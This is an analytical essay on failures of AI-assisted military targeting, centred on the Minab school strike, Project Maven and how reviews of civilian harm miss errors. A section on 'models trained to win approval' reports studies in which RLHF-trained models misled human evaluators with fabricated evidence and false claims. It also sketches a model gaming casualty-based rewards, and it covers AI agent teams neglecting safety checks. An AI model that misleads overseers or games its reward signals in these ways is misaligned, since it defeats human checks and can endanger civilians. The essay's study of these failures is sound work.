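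The military had meanwhile cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian harm. Torpey reports that these teams had shrunk by roughly 90 percent across the Defense Department, to fewer than 20 people, and that the team at US Central Command (Centcom) had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. One person could not have done much, because spending five minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 83 hours. At that pace, the old team of ten could have reviewed them all in about one working day.

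Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day's strikes left less time for extra confirmation. The missiles arrived while parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead.

### What planners thought they were hitting

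The first accounts disagreed about why the school was hit. In a March Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one unnamed person said the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. A second said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missiles had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it. A third recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list". If the missiles had missed a depot, a correct record for the school might not have saved it. Later reports all describe an outdated record, which makes a miss less likely.

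Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Centcom, instead emphasised the base when he testified to a House committee on 19 May. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026), he said that the school was "on an active" IRGC cruise missile base and that this made the case more complex than the average strike. He could be right about the base even though a wall separated the school from it. If so, the old label was still correct for most of the compound and wrong for one building. The error would then have been harder to notice, because an analyst who checked whether the base was still in use would have found that it was. But a school does not become a lawful target because it is next to a base, or even inside one.

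A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports the mission's finding that US forces had not done "everything feasible to verify" the target, as Article 57 requires. The mission also called the conduct reckless, a finding that depends on what the planners knew. If they did dismiss warnings about old intelligence, that would support the finding. US officials did not answer the mission's requests for information, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

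The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its own report. The military had evidence almost immediately, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, and Cooper agreed in May to release an unclassified version. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the defense secretary's advisers had told staff to expect no release before 3 November. There was still no sign of a public version in early December. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review.

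### What part AI played

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's investigation pointed to US responsibility, and that officials did not think new technology was likely to be the cause. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources partly blamed how people had used Maven.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| March | Unnamed officials, in The New York Times | Probably a human error of a kind common in war |
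| March | Unnamed former officials and others, in Semafor | The people who built the target list missed changes at the site |
| May | Admiral Cooper, in public testimony | The school was on an active missile base (he did not discuss AI in the reported exchanges) |
| September | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation, relayed by Torpey | Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven; intelligence and satellite images were also out of date |
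| September | A Palantir spokesperson, relayed by Torpey | The company is not responsible for the data, and nothing shows its software was at fault |

The accounts from March and September can both be true. An outdated record could have caused the error, and reliance on Maven could help explain why nobody caught it. According to Torpey, planners entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Those users would take the absence of a flag as a sign that the record was sound, and would have less reason to check its age. Reviewers would then reject fewer invalid nominations, because they were relying on Maven for checks it did not perform.

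This is hard to reconcile with the report that people ignored warnings about old intelligence. If users had those warnings on their screens, they can hardly have been waiting for Maven to produce one. The warnings may have been in the databases but not carried over into Maven, or different people may have seen them. The published accounts do not establish which happened. A missing warning would require a change to the software, but commanders would have to fix the problem if users saw the warning and carried on.

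Palantir says it is not responsible for "identifying intelligence deficiencies." The company has contracts to protect, but two people familiar with those contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. The software may have done everything the contract required and still given its users the impression that it checked its sources. It began doing so only after the strike.

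The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. None of these accounts links a language model to the school in particular. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played, but the Pentagon had not answered publicly by late September.

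Several of the most important details, including the 2019 note, the ignored warnings and the reliance on Maven, come from unnamed people who described an unpublished investigation. The senators, Torpey and The Decoder all repeat other outlets' reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence. The changes at the school are much better established because anyone can buy the satellite images. Cooper told Congress that the attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike.

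### Would a date check, a critic or an audit have helped?

A separate check of the evidence's date would probably have missed the mistake in Belgrade, because the officers had worked out the target's location only weeks earlier. The outdated record was the embassy's, and a search around the target did not return it because it gave a location four miles away. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to ask when anyone had last updated the list of protected sites for all of Belgrade. The United States was bombing only a few cities in April 1999, so keeping their lists current was more feasible than doing so for cities around the globe, which Tenet reasonably said nobody can do.

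The location check, another of the eight, had a much better chance of catching the error. A reviewer who asked what the coordinates were based on would have learned that they came from a rough estimate. Tenet similarly said that nominations in cities should state how confident the agency is in a location and what evidence supports it.

In Minab, the system apparently did check the date, and it gave the right warning. The warning meant that somebody should look again, but it could not show that the building was a school. Looking again was practical only if few enough other targets had the same warning, and nobody has published that number. If 400 out of 1,000 had it, and an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare each site with a recent image and a public map, the work would take 133 hours. Ten analysts could finish it in less than two working days, and according to the senators, the administration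 had spent weeks planning the war.

Fresh satellite images would probably not have helped a critic do better than the reviewers of the Belgrade target, since the embassy had no markings visible from above and looked like a plausible office. Even without images, a critic could have done more by asking for evidence that this particular building belonged to the directorate, because the only evidence was the estimate. Today, a language model might also find the 1997 report with the embassy's correct address, but it would then have to convert that address into coordinates, which is the step that went wrong in 1999.

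The same critic would very likely have caught the error in Minab. The analyst in 2019 apparently noticed the change without already knowing about the school, although a playground is easier to spot in a photograph with that knowledge. Semafor reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new images, and that reviewers who had not made one had little reason to doubt the target. But the critic would have had to examine each building separately. If Cooper is right about the base, a critic that checked only whether the compound was military would have found that it was.

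A random audit would probably not have found either building. A team that checked 100 of the 1,000 targets that included the Minab school would have had about a 10 percent chance of drawing it. Checking one target in ten would have given similar odds in Belgrade, and a team that drew the building would still have had to locate the address independently instead of repeating the circular comparison. Sampling by risk would have worked much better in Belgrade. The CIA had never before assembled a target nomination by itself, so a team that examined every nomination produced in an unfamiliar way would have picked this one.

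For Minab, the best audit would have sampled the database before the war. If 5 percent of the entries with an age warning described a building's use wrongly, a team that checked 100 of them against new images would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one error, and would have found five on average. In that case, commanders would have learned that about one in twenty of the warnings they were about to ignore concerned a wrong target, although the audit would probably not have corrected the entry for the school.

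### Mistakes that somebody had already seen

Before both the Belgrade and Minab strikes, people who worked for the US government knew, or had good reason to suspect, that something was wrong. The approvers went ahead either without that knowledge or without acting on it. Both cases therefore differ from errors that no one in the chain can see, such as an unrecorded change of tenant at the compound.

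More reviewers with the same databases would have achieved little. Consulting people with other sources of knowledge, such as diplomats who had been to receptions at the new embassy, would have been more useful. The officer in 1999 could make a good argument but had no sure way of getting it to anyone with the power to delay the strike. Debate experiments do not test this problem, because every argument goes straight to a judge whose only task is to weigh it.

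Engineers can link the 2019 analyst's tool to the targeting database, and doing so might have saved the school. But the link would not have made anyone heed the age warnings, which were reportedly already in the system. To address those warnings and doubts like the one the officer raised by phone, a command could require an automatic hold on any target with an unresolved doubt until a named person resolves or overrides it. Commanders could still strike quickly in an emergency, but one of them would have to sign the override.

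Such a rule could delay many strikes on valid targets. After any disaster in a large organisation, investigators can usually find somebody who had noticed something, but nobody looks for the doubts raised about targets that turned out to be valid. Mistakes that no one noticed are also less likely to become public, so we cannot infer from these two cases how common they are. A command could find out by reviewing old nominations that it now knows were valid or invalid and counting how many in each group had an open query or an ignored warning. If valid targets had them as often as invalid ones, holding every such target would delay strikes without reducing the share that were wrong.

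## Whether errors are found after the strike

A command can use an old nomination to test a reviewer, a critic or software only if somebody has since found out whether the nomination was valid. Alignment researchers usually get their ground truth from answer keys, hidden texts or programs that a computer can run, but a command has to get most of its ground truth by examining places it has bombed.

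### How the military looks back at a strike

The routine check is battle damage assessment, a review of what a strike hit and with what effect. Cohen's July 2026 report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes its three stages. In the first two, analysts settle basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the wider mission.

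The basic questions assume that the target was chosen correctly. If a bomb flattens the main building of the compound, analysts can truthfully record a hit on the intended target and heavy damage, whether the building held rockets or flour. A second explosion would suggest rockets. The lack of one ought to raise doubt, but an analyst will notice that only if they are looking for it. Obvious mistakes can still surface early. Within a week of the Minab strike, the first two stages indicated that US forces had hit a school.

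Civilian casualty reviews begin with a report of possible harm. The report sometimes comes from the military itself, but more often from an aid group, a news outlet or someone on social media. Reviewers class the report as credible if the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Azmat Khan (2021) of The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 such reviews, covering strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Reviewers had found the report credible in 216 of the 1,311. They often dismissed reports because the military had no record of a strike at that place and time, or because they thought the evidence too weak or vague.

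Casualty records give only a rough idea of how many nominations were wrong. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon was already on its way, which can happen even when the target is a real rocket store. A wrong nomination can also go unreviewed, because a bomb that destroys an empty grocer's shop at night kills nobody.

Journalists, casualty monitors and UN missions add evidence that the military often lacks, especially testimony from survivors. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the Minab strike from video, other open-source material, human rights reports, and interviews with researchers and civilians inside and outside Iran. But outsiders seldom see the target folder, so even when they establish that a family died in a house, they may not learn what the approver believed was there.

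### Errors that nobody goes looking for

Even a conscientious review of every strike would be incomplete, because the approver's decision determines which nominations are reviewed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The usual example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases him, so its records cannot show whether the people it kept in jail were dangerous. Similarly, a force rarely finds out whether a nomination it rejected was valid.

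Analysts who assess an approved strike often rely on the intelligence that led to it. If the entry "weapons storage" misled the approver, it can mislead the analysts too. A judge's decision to release a defendant gets a more independent check, because police who later arrest the defendant don't rely on the judge's file.

In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, 60 of the 100 invalid ones rest on an outdated record. The reviewer rejects 80 targets and approves 920. Of those approved, 65 are wrong, 57 of them because of the outdated record. Suppose the analysts who assess the strikes see the same record, so they find only 5 percent of those 57 errors and 80 percent of the other 8, and record about 9 mistakes in total. Suppose also that the command counts all 80 rejections as correct because nobody has checked them.

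| | In the command's records | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets among the 920 approved | 9 (1.0%) | 65 (7.1%) |
| Valid targets among the 80 rejected | 0 | 45 |
| Share of invalid nominations the reviewer stopped | 90% | 35% |

A commander with these records would think the reviewer excellent and might reasonably ask for faster approvals.

A court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a command can try to find out what a building contained whether or not it bombed it. It could keep drones over a few dozen randomly chosen rejected sites for a week or two. Where troops or local partners control the ground, it could also send investigators to a random sample of the sites it struck. If they visited 100 of the 920 and could always tell what the building had been, they would expect to find seven wrong targets, whereas the command's own records would show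 one.

### Official and independent counts

No armed force has published a sample like that, but reporters have done something similar. Between late 2016 and June 2021, The New York Times visited the sites of 60 incidents in Iraq and Syria where the U.S. military had judged reports of civilian casualties credible, and about three dozen where it had dismissed the reports or not yet assessed them. At these sites and dozens more in Afghanistan, the newspaper found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. The military's official toll was 1,417 civilians for the campaign in Iraq and Syria, and at least 188 for Afghanistan since 2018.

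The reporters chose many of these sites because of existing allegations, so their findings don't give an error rate. *The Uncounted* (2017), an earlier investigation by Khan and Anand Gopal, came closer. It examined 103 strikes in three areas of northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians, while the US-led coalition's own figures implied one in 157. Three areas can't represent the whole war, and some of those deaths probably occurred at valid targets, but so large a gap is hard to explain by the choice of areas.

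The assessments that Khan obtained help explain why errors were missed. In many cases, the command that had approved a strike also examined it. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They regularly dismissed reports because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to be conclusive and could not show people inside buildings. In July 2016, special operations forces reported killing 85 fighters near the Syrian village of Tokhar. The forces had hit houses where families were sheltering, killing more than 120 villagers.

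Occasionally an error is discovered by accident. In April 2016, the military announced that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for the Islamic State, in a house in Mosul. Months later he was arrested at the Turkish border. The strike had killed four civilians. If Prakash had stayed in hiding, the records might still list the strike as a success.

A spokesman for Centcom told The Times that the military investigates each credible instance of civilian harm and tries to learn from its mistakes. But when the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University studied civilian deaths in 2018, one researcher tried to analyse the military's assessments together, and almost all of his findings were cut from the final version. So the errors the military had recorded did little to show which kinds of intelligence failed most often. The civilian harm programme that began in 2022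 was supposed to change this. Reports of harm were to prompt an assessment, and its lessons would go into training. According to ProPublica, the programme had around 200 people before the Trump administration cut its staff.

In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near the Somali town of El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, The Intercept (2019) reported. By February 2020, the command had still acknowledged no other civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. Its own documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports of harm from the first half of 2019 alone. Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, according to The Nation.

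More recent counts from Yemen are closer to each other, at least for deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares its own records with the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties in 2025. The Pentagon accepted that it had killed 153 civilians in Yemen, 148 of them in strikes on a port and a detention centre. Airwars had counted at least 224. The Pentagon's total comes from three incidents, all of which Airwars had referred to it, while Airwars had documented at least 30. The Pentagon therefore accepted about two-thirds as many deaths as Airwars counted, but only a tenth as many incidents. The number of incidents matters more for estimating how often approvers are wrong, and the Pentagon's count omits most of the smaller ones.

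Outside counts can also be wrong. Monitors depend on local reports, and whoever controls an area can influence what people there say. The resulting counts can be too low as well as too high. The Pentagon accepted that a strike on a house in Sanaa killed five people, while Airwars had first recorded three or four deaths.

### The assessment of Minab that nobody ordered

Three people familiar with the matter told Cohen that the third stage of damage assessment almost always begins immediately after a notable strike. The DIA took part in the earlier, quicker stages for the Minab strike, but as of early July, more than four months later, the Pentagon had not asked it to carry out the third.

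A US official said the separate internal investigation, led by an officer from outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third stage. According to the official, the two could not run at the same time because the early findings called for a thorough inquiry by people with no ties to Centcom or any agency involved in the strike. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead. The DIA would not have decided who was at fault, but investigators could have used its work as evidence.

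The official's concern about independence is reasonable, because the DIA is one of the four agencies that normally vet nominations and might have had to judge its own work. But an inquiry into fault moves slowly, and commanders in a continuing war need to know quickly which records are unreliable. Cohen's sources said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though it could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. The official attributed the delay since April to the need to look further into failures that went back years.

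The sources suspected that senior leaders also wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year, the DIA completed a third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without waiting for Centcom to ask. It found that the strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contrary to President Trump's claim. After the finding reached the press, the White House and the defense secretary were angry with the agency's leaders, and its director later lost his job. The sources are anonymous and were describing other people's motives, so the official explanation could be the whole story. Still, analysts who have seen a director lose his job after an unwelcome finding have a reason to soften the next one, which would make their assessments less reliable as ground truth.

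### Somalia before and after Maven

There are so few official findings that outsiders have to compare casualty counts to judge whether AI has made targeting more accurate. The most direct attempt is Shabibi's study of Somalia, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. The study compares the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

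| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but with numbers that small, chance alone could produce the difference.

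Several other changes at around the same time could each have raised both the number of strikes and the share that went wrong. In early 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas for most of the Obama years the person also had to threaten the United States. The military and the intelligence agencies also had to coordinate less before a strike.

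The directive took effect some months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes strikes under the looser rules. Comparing only the strikes from those months with later ones would remove part of the directive's effect, but it would leave even fewer strikes to compare. It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

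Maven may well have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. Manson, whose book the study draws on, reports that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10 percent. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali counts do not support that claim, but they cannot refute it, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the new rules without the software.

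### Models trained to win approval

Military commands that have no record of outcomes could still train software on past approvals. AI developers have done something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on RLHF, most of which did not report how often raters agreed with one another.

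In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, for example, because pilot participants had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People with some relevant skill then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and Wen and colleagues checked their verdicts against the correct ones.

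After training, people approved the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. People also became worse at spotting errors.

| Wrong outputs that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward learned from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
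| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The participants used the full three minutes on answers from the model both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied more on running their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In a set of 1,000 target nominations, with 900 valid and 5 percent of those rejected, the error rate among approved targets would rise from 4.6 to 7.1 percent if reviewers got worse by as much as the people in the table's first row. The approval rate would also rise, which a commander might take as a sign of better nominations.

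Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had been almost perfect at finding flaws other researchers had deliberately trained a model to produce. It did little better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary training. A command that tests its reviewers with planted faults should therefore not assume they will do as well on errors a model has learned to make convincing.

The models of 2024 are long out of date, but later work points to the same mechanism. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI shopping assistants trained to satisfy users. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent after training. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The models' internal estimates of what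 was true changed much less than what they told customers. An approver who asks a model whether anyone has confirmed the compound's use in the past year would be most at risk of being misled when the folder contains no answer.

Training on correct answers avoids much of this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being right, its accuracy improved, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. But this kind of training can still reward poor reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *ContextRL* (2026) examined about 230,000 answers from a model trained in this way on questions about images, and found that 8.9 percent reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In targeting, a model might infer that a building holds rockets because trucks visit it at night, and be right. If developers rewarded that success, the model would rely more heavily on trucks in later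 cases, and could mistake a wholesale grocer's for a rocket store.

Mathematics and programming have quick, reliable checks, so developers can mark millions of answers. To score a model's choice of targets, they would depend on whatever the armed forces recorded. If they used damage assessments from the first two stages, a model could score well by nominating buildings that are easy to hit. If they used casualty reviews like those Khan obtained, every error that nobody reported would count as a success. The model could then improve its score by choosing better targets, or by favouring places with no phone signal and no aid workers, where reports of harm seldom get out. To tell which had happened, somebody would have to visit the sites of strikes that had drawn no complaints.

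## Reviewers under pressure of time, volume and rank

Even if a command had a complete record of its past mistakes, its reviewers would still need enough time to look for new ones and enough authority to stop a strike. Researchers who test oversight methods usually give the judge time to read the material, only one task and the final decision. A target reviewer may have a few minutes and a dozen other tasks, and may answer to an officer who wants the strike.

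### Minutes per target in Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. It describes a joint US-Israeli campaign, so these figures may include Israeli strikes. Admiral Cooper, who counted only strikes by US forces, said on 11 March that they had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Woodcock and Dorsey cite about 5,000 in the first 96 hours, which is hard to reconcile with Cooper's count unless it also includes Israeli strikes.

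More than 50,000 US service members deployed to the region, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), but none of these accounts gives the number who reviewed targets. If there were 20, as in the 18th Airborne Corps cell that used Maven, and each spent ten hours a day solely on this work, together they would have 12,000 minutes a day to review targets.

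| Pace | Targets per day | Time per target, one reviewer each | Time per reviewer, three for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average of the first 11 days | 500 | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Average of the first month | 430 | 28 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Maven's reported capacity with language models | 5,000 | 2.4 minutes | 48 seconds |

The nomination of the compound contained eight claims. If each takes three minutes to check, a reviewer needs 24 minutes to check them all. With 12 minutes, the reviewer can check four, and will miss half the errors if they are spread evenly across the claims. With 2.4 minutes, the reviewer can't finish checking one.

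Normal vetting is far slower. Each agency has ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets, or half a working day per target. An agency that handled one batch at a time would need 500 working days, about two years, to vet 1,000 targets.

But staff can review a fixed building before a war starts. If the 20 reviewers had worked on the first day's targets for three weeks beforehand, they would have had more than four hours for each target. The school in Minab was one of those targets, so haste on 28 February cannot fully explain why the school was still on the list. Haste matters more in the final validation before a strike, and for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a launcher that has just fired a missile.

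### Whether faster tools leave more time for judgment

Cooper argues that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and says people will always make the final decision. In Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel who works on AI, writes that forces often missed important targets when people had to sort surveillance data by hand. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove off before US forces could hit them. An analyst who no longer has to gather the data could spend that time checking whether a targeted compound is actually a grocer's shop.

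Automating data collection could give analysts much more time to think about each target. If they once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data, as Project Maven's first director said, they had 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour day. If software did all the collecting, they would have about 33 times as long to think about the same number of targets, but if their command also nominated 33 times as many targets, they would have no more time for each one than before.

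Cutting staff can also use up the time that automation saves. If the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell had spent 3% of their time on analysis, they would have done as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. The 20 people in the Airborne Corps cell could do only a third as much, even if Maven did all their collecting. This is only a rough illustration, because the 3% figure comes from a different staff and many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts.

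Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Noah Sylvia of RUSI similarly told Harding, in *AI at war in Iran*, that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to produce targets. Sylvia still expected US reviewers to spend longer than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. Neither gave measured review times. The Pentagon could answer much of this criticism by publishing the median time per target before and after it adopted Maven.

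### When each reviewer relies on the others

Fecteau defends the process by pointing to its layers of analysts, lawyers and commanders. Several independent checks should catch more mistakes than one, but each reviewer may take less care because others will also look. An imagery analyst may confirm that trucks visit the compound but leave it to whoever handles the phone call to establish what the compound is used for now. The lawyer may then assume that vetting settled this, and the approver may assume that the lawyer asked about it.

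Suppose a lone reviewer catches 80 of 100 invalid nominations. Three equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are independent would let only about one through. But if each relaxes and catches only 40 percent, they would let about 22 through, slightly more than the lone reviewer's 20. The folder would also show three approvals instead of one, so the commander would probably trust it more. Fecteau himself worries about groupthink, in which people agree with an AI recommendation because it seems certain, when they should challenge it.

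Psychologists call this relaxation diffusion of responsibility. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané reported that people were less likely to act in an emergency if they believed others knew about it too. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in AI agents. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two incompatible goals: to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

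With three of the models, the teams' software caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. With the other two, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest, 3 points, on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted one gap from the other. Because the goals conflict, the teams' less safe software also tended to save more money. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between safety and savings as the right one.

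To find out why the teams did worse, they had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished system, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams were less likely to do these things. This difference accounted for 84 percent of the average gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

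More review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, peer review among the coders and review by the manager, and told the reviewers to focus on safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams near or above the single agent's level, except with one model on the news task. The written requirements did not lead agents to test more often, but they seem to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

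Target review has no obvious equivalent of the safety lead. The commander has the authority but usually sees only a brief. The vetting agencies see more of the evidence, but each covers its own discipline and none can stop the strike. A command could give one person the job of reading the whole folder and the power to halt the nomination. Results from Claude agents may not apply to other models, and are even less likely to apply to officers, who have careers to protect and may fear delaying an attack that would have saved lives.

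### Patriot and Aegis

How much a human check adds also depends on what an organisation trains people to do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot system with the Navy's Aegis. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles and can guide interceptors to shoot them down. In either system, a person can identify each object and decide whether to fire, or the software can do both unless somebody stops it.

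The Army relied more on the software. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training had too many rote drills and too little practice in exercising judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also gave crews reason to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified object, so human approval did not prevent the mistake. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical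 failures, including Patriot's displays and software and the way the Army operated it.

The Navy leaves more of the identification to people. Several qualified sailors help to identify each object on the Aegis radar, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to have as many aircraft as possible investigate an object that did not respond. If there was no time, crews had to assume the object was an enemy. By contrast, the law presumes that a house or a school is civilian when its use is in doubt.

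The Navy's approach did not prevent a far deadlier mistake in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier.

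Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training can make people trust an automated system too much. Their comparison makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. It includes no figures for how often each crew identified aircraft correctly, so nobody can calculate error rates from it. The Navy manual is also weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned, because it appeared three years after they shot down the airliner.

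*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon system is in the field, and that the Pentagon should therefore certify systems before awarding contracts. Design matters, because an approver can't check a record that the interface hides. But the Army and Navy operated two very similar systems in quite different ways, so commanders can still change a good deal after a system arrives.

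### Who sets the threshold and who may refuse

Under Army doctrine, as Fecteau summarises it, the commander has the final say on the target and the acceptable risk. Commanders work within rules of engagement set by their superiors. Most people below the commander, including the vetting agencies and the lawyer, can object but not refuse. Members of the US forces must disobey a clearly unlawful order, but an attack on a building with an old database entry will seldom look clearly unlawful.

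A reviewer with doubts also needs to know how much doubt should prevent approval. Suppose a commander considers it k times as bad to hit a wrong target as to lose a valid one. The commander should then approve a target only if the probability that it is valid is greater than k/(k + 1). This threshold is 90 percent if k is 9, and 99 percent if k is 99. A reviewer can estimate the probability from the evidence, but somebody with authority has to choose k. The legal duty to verify the target applies whatever value they choose.

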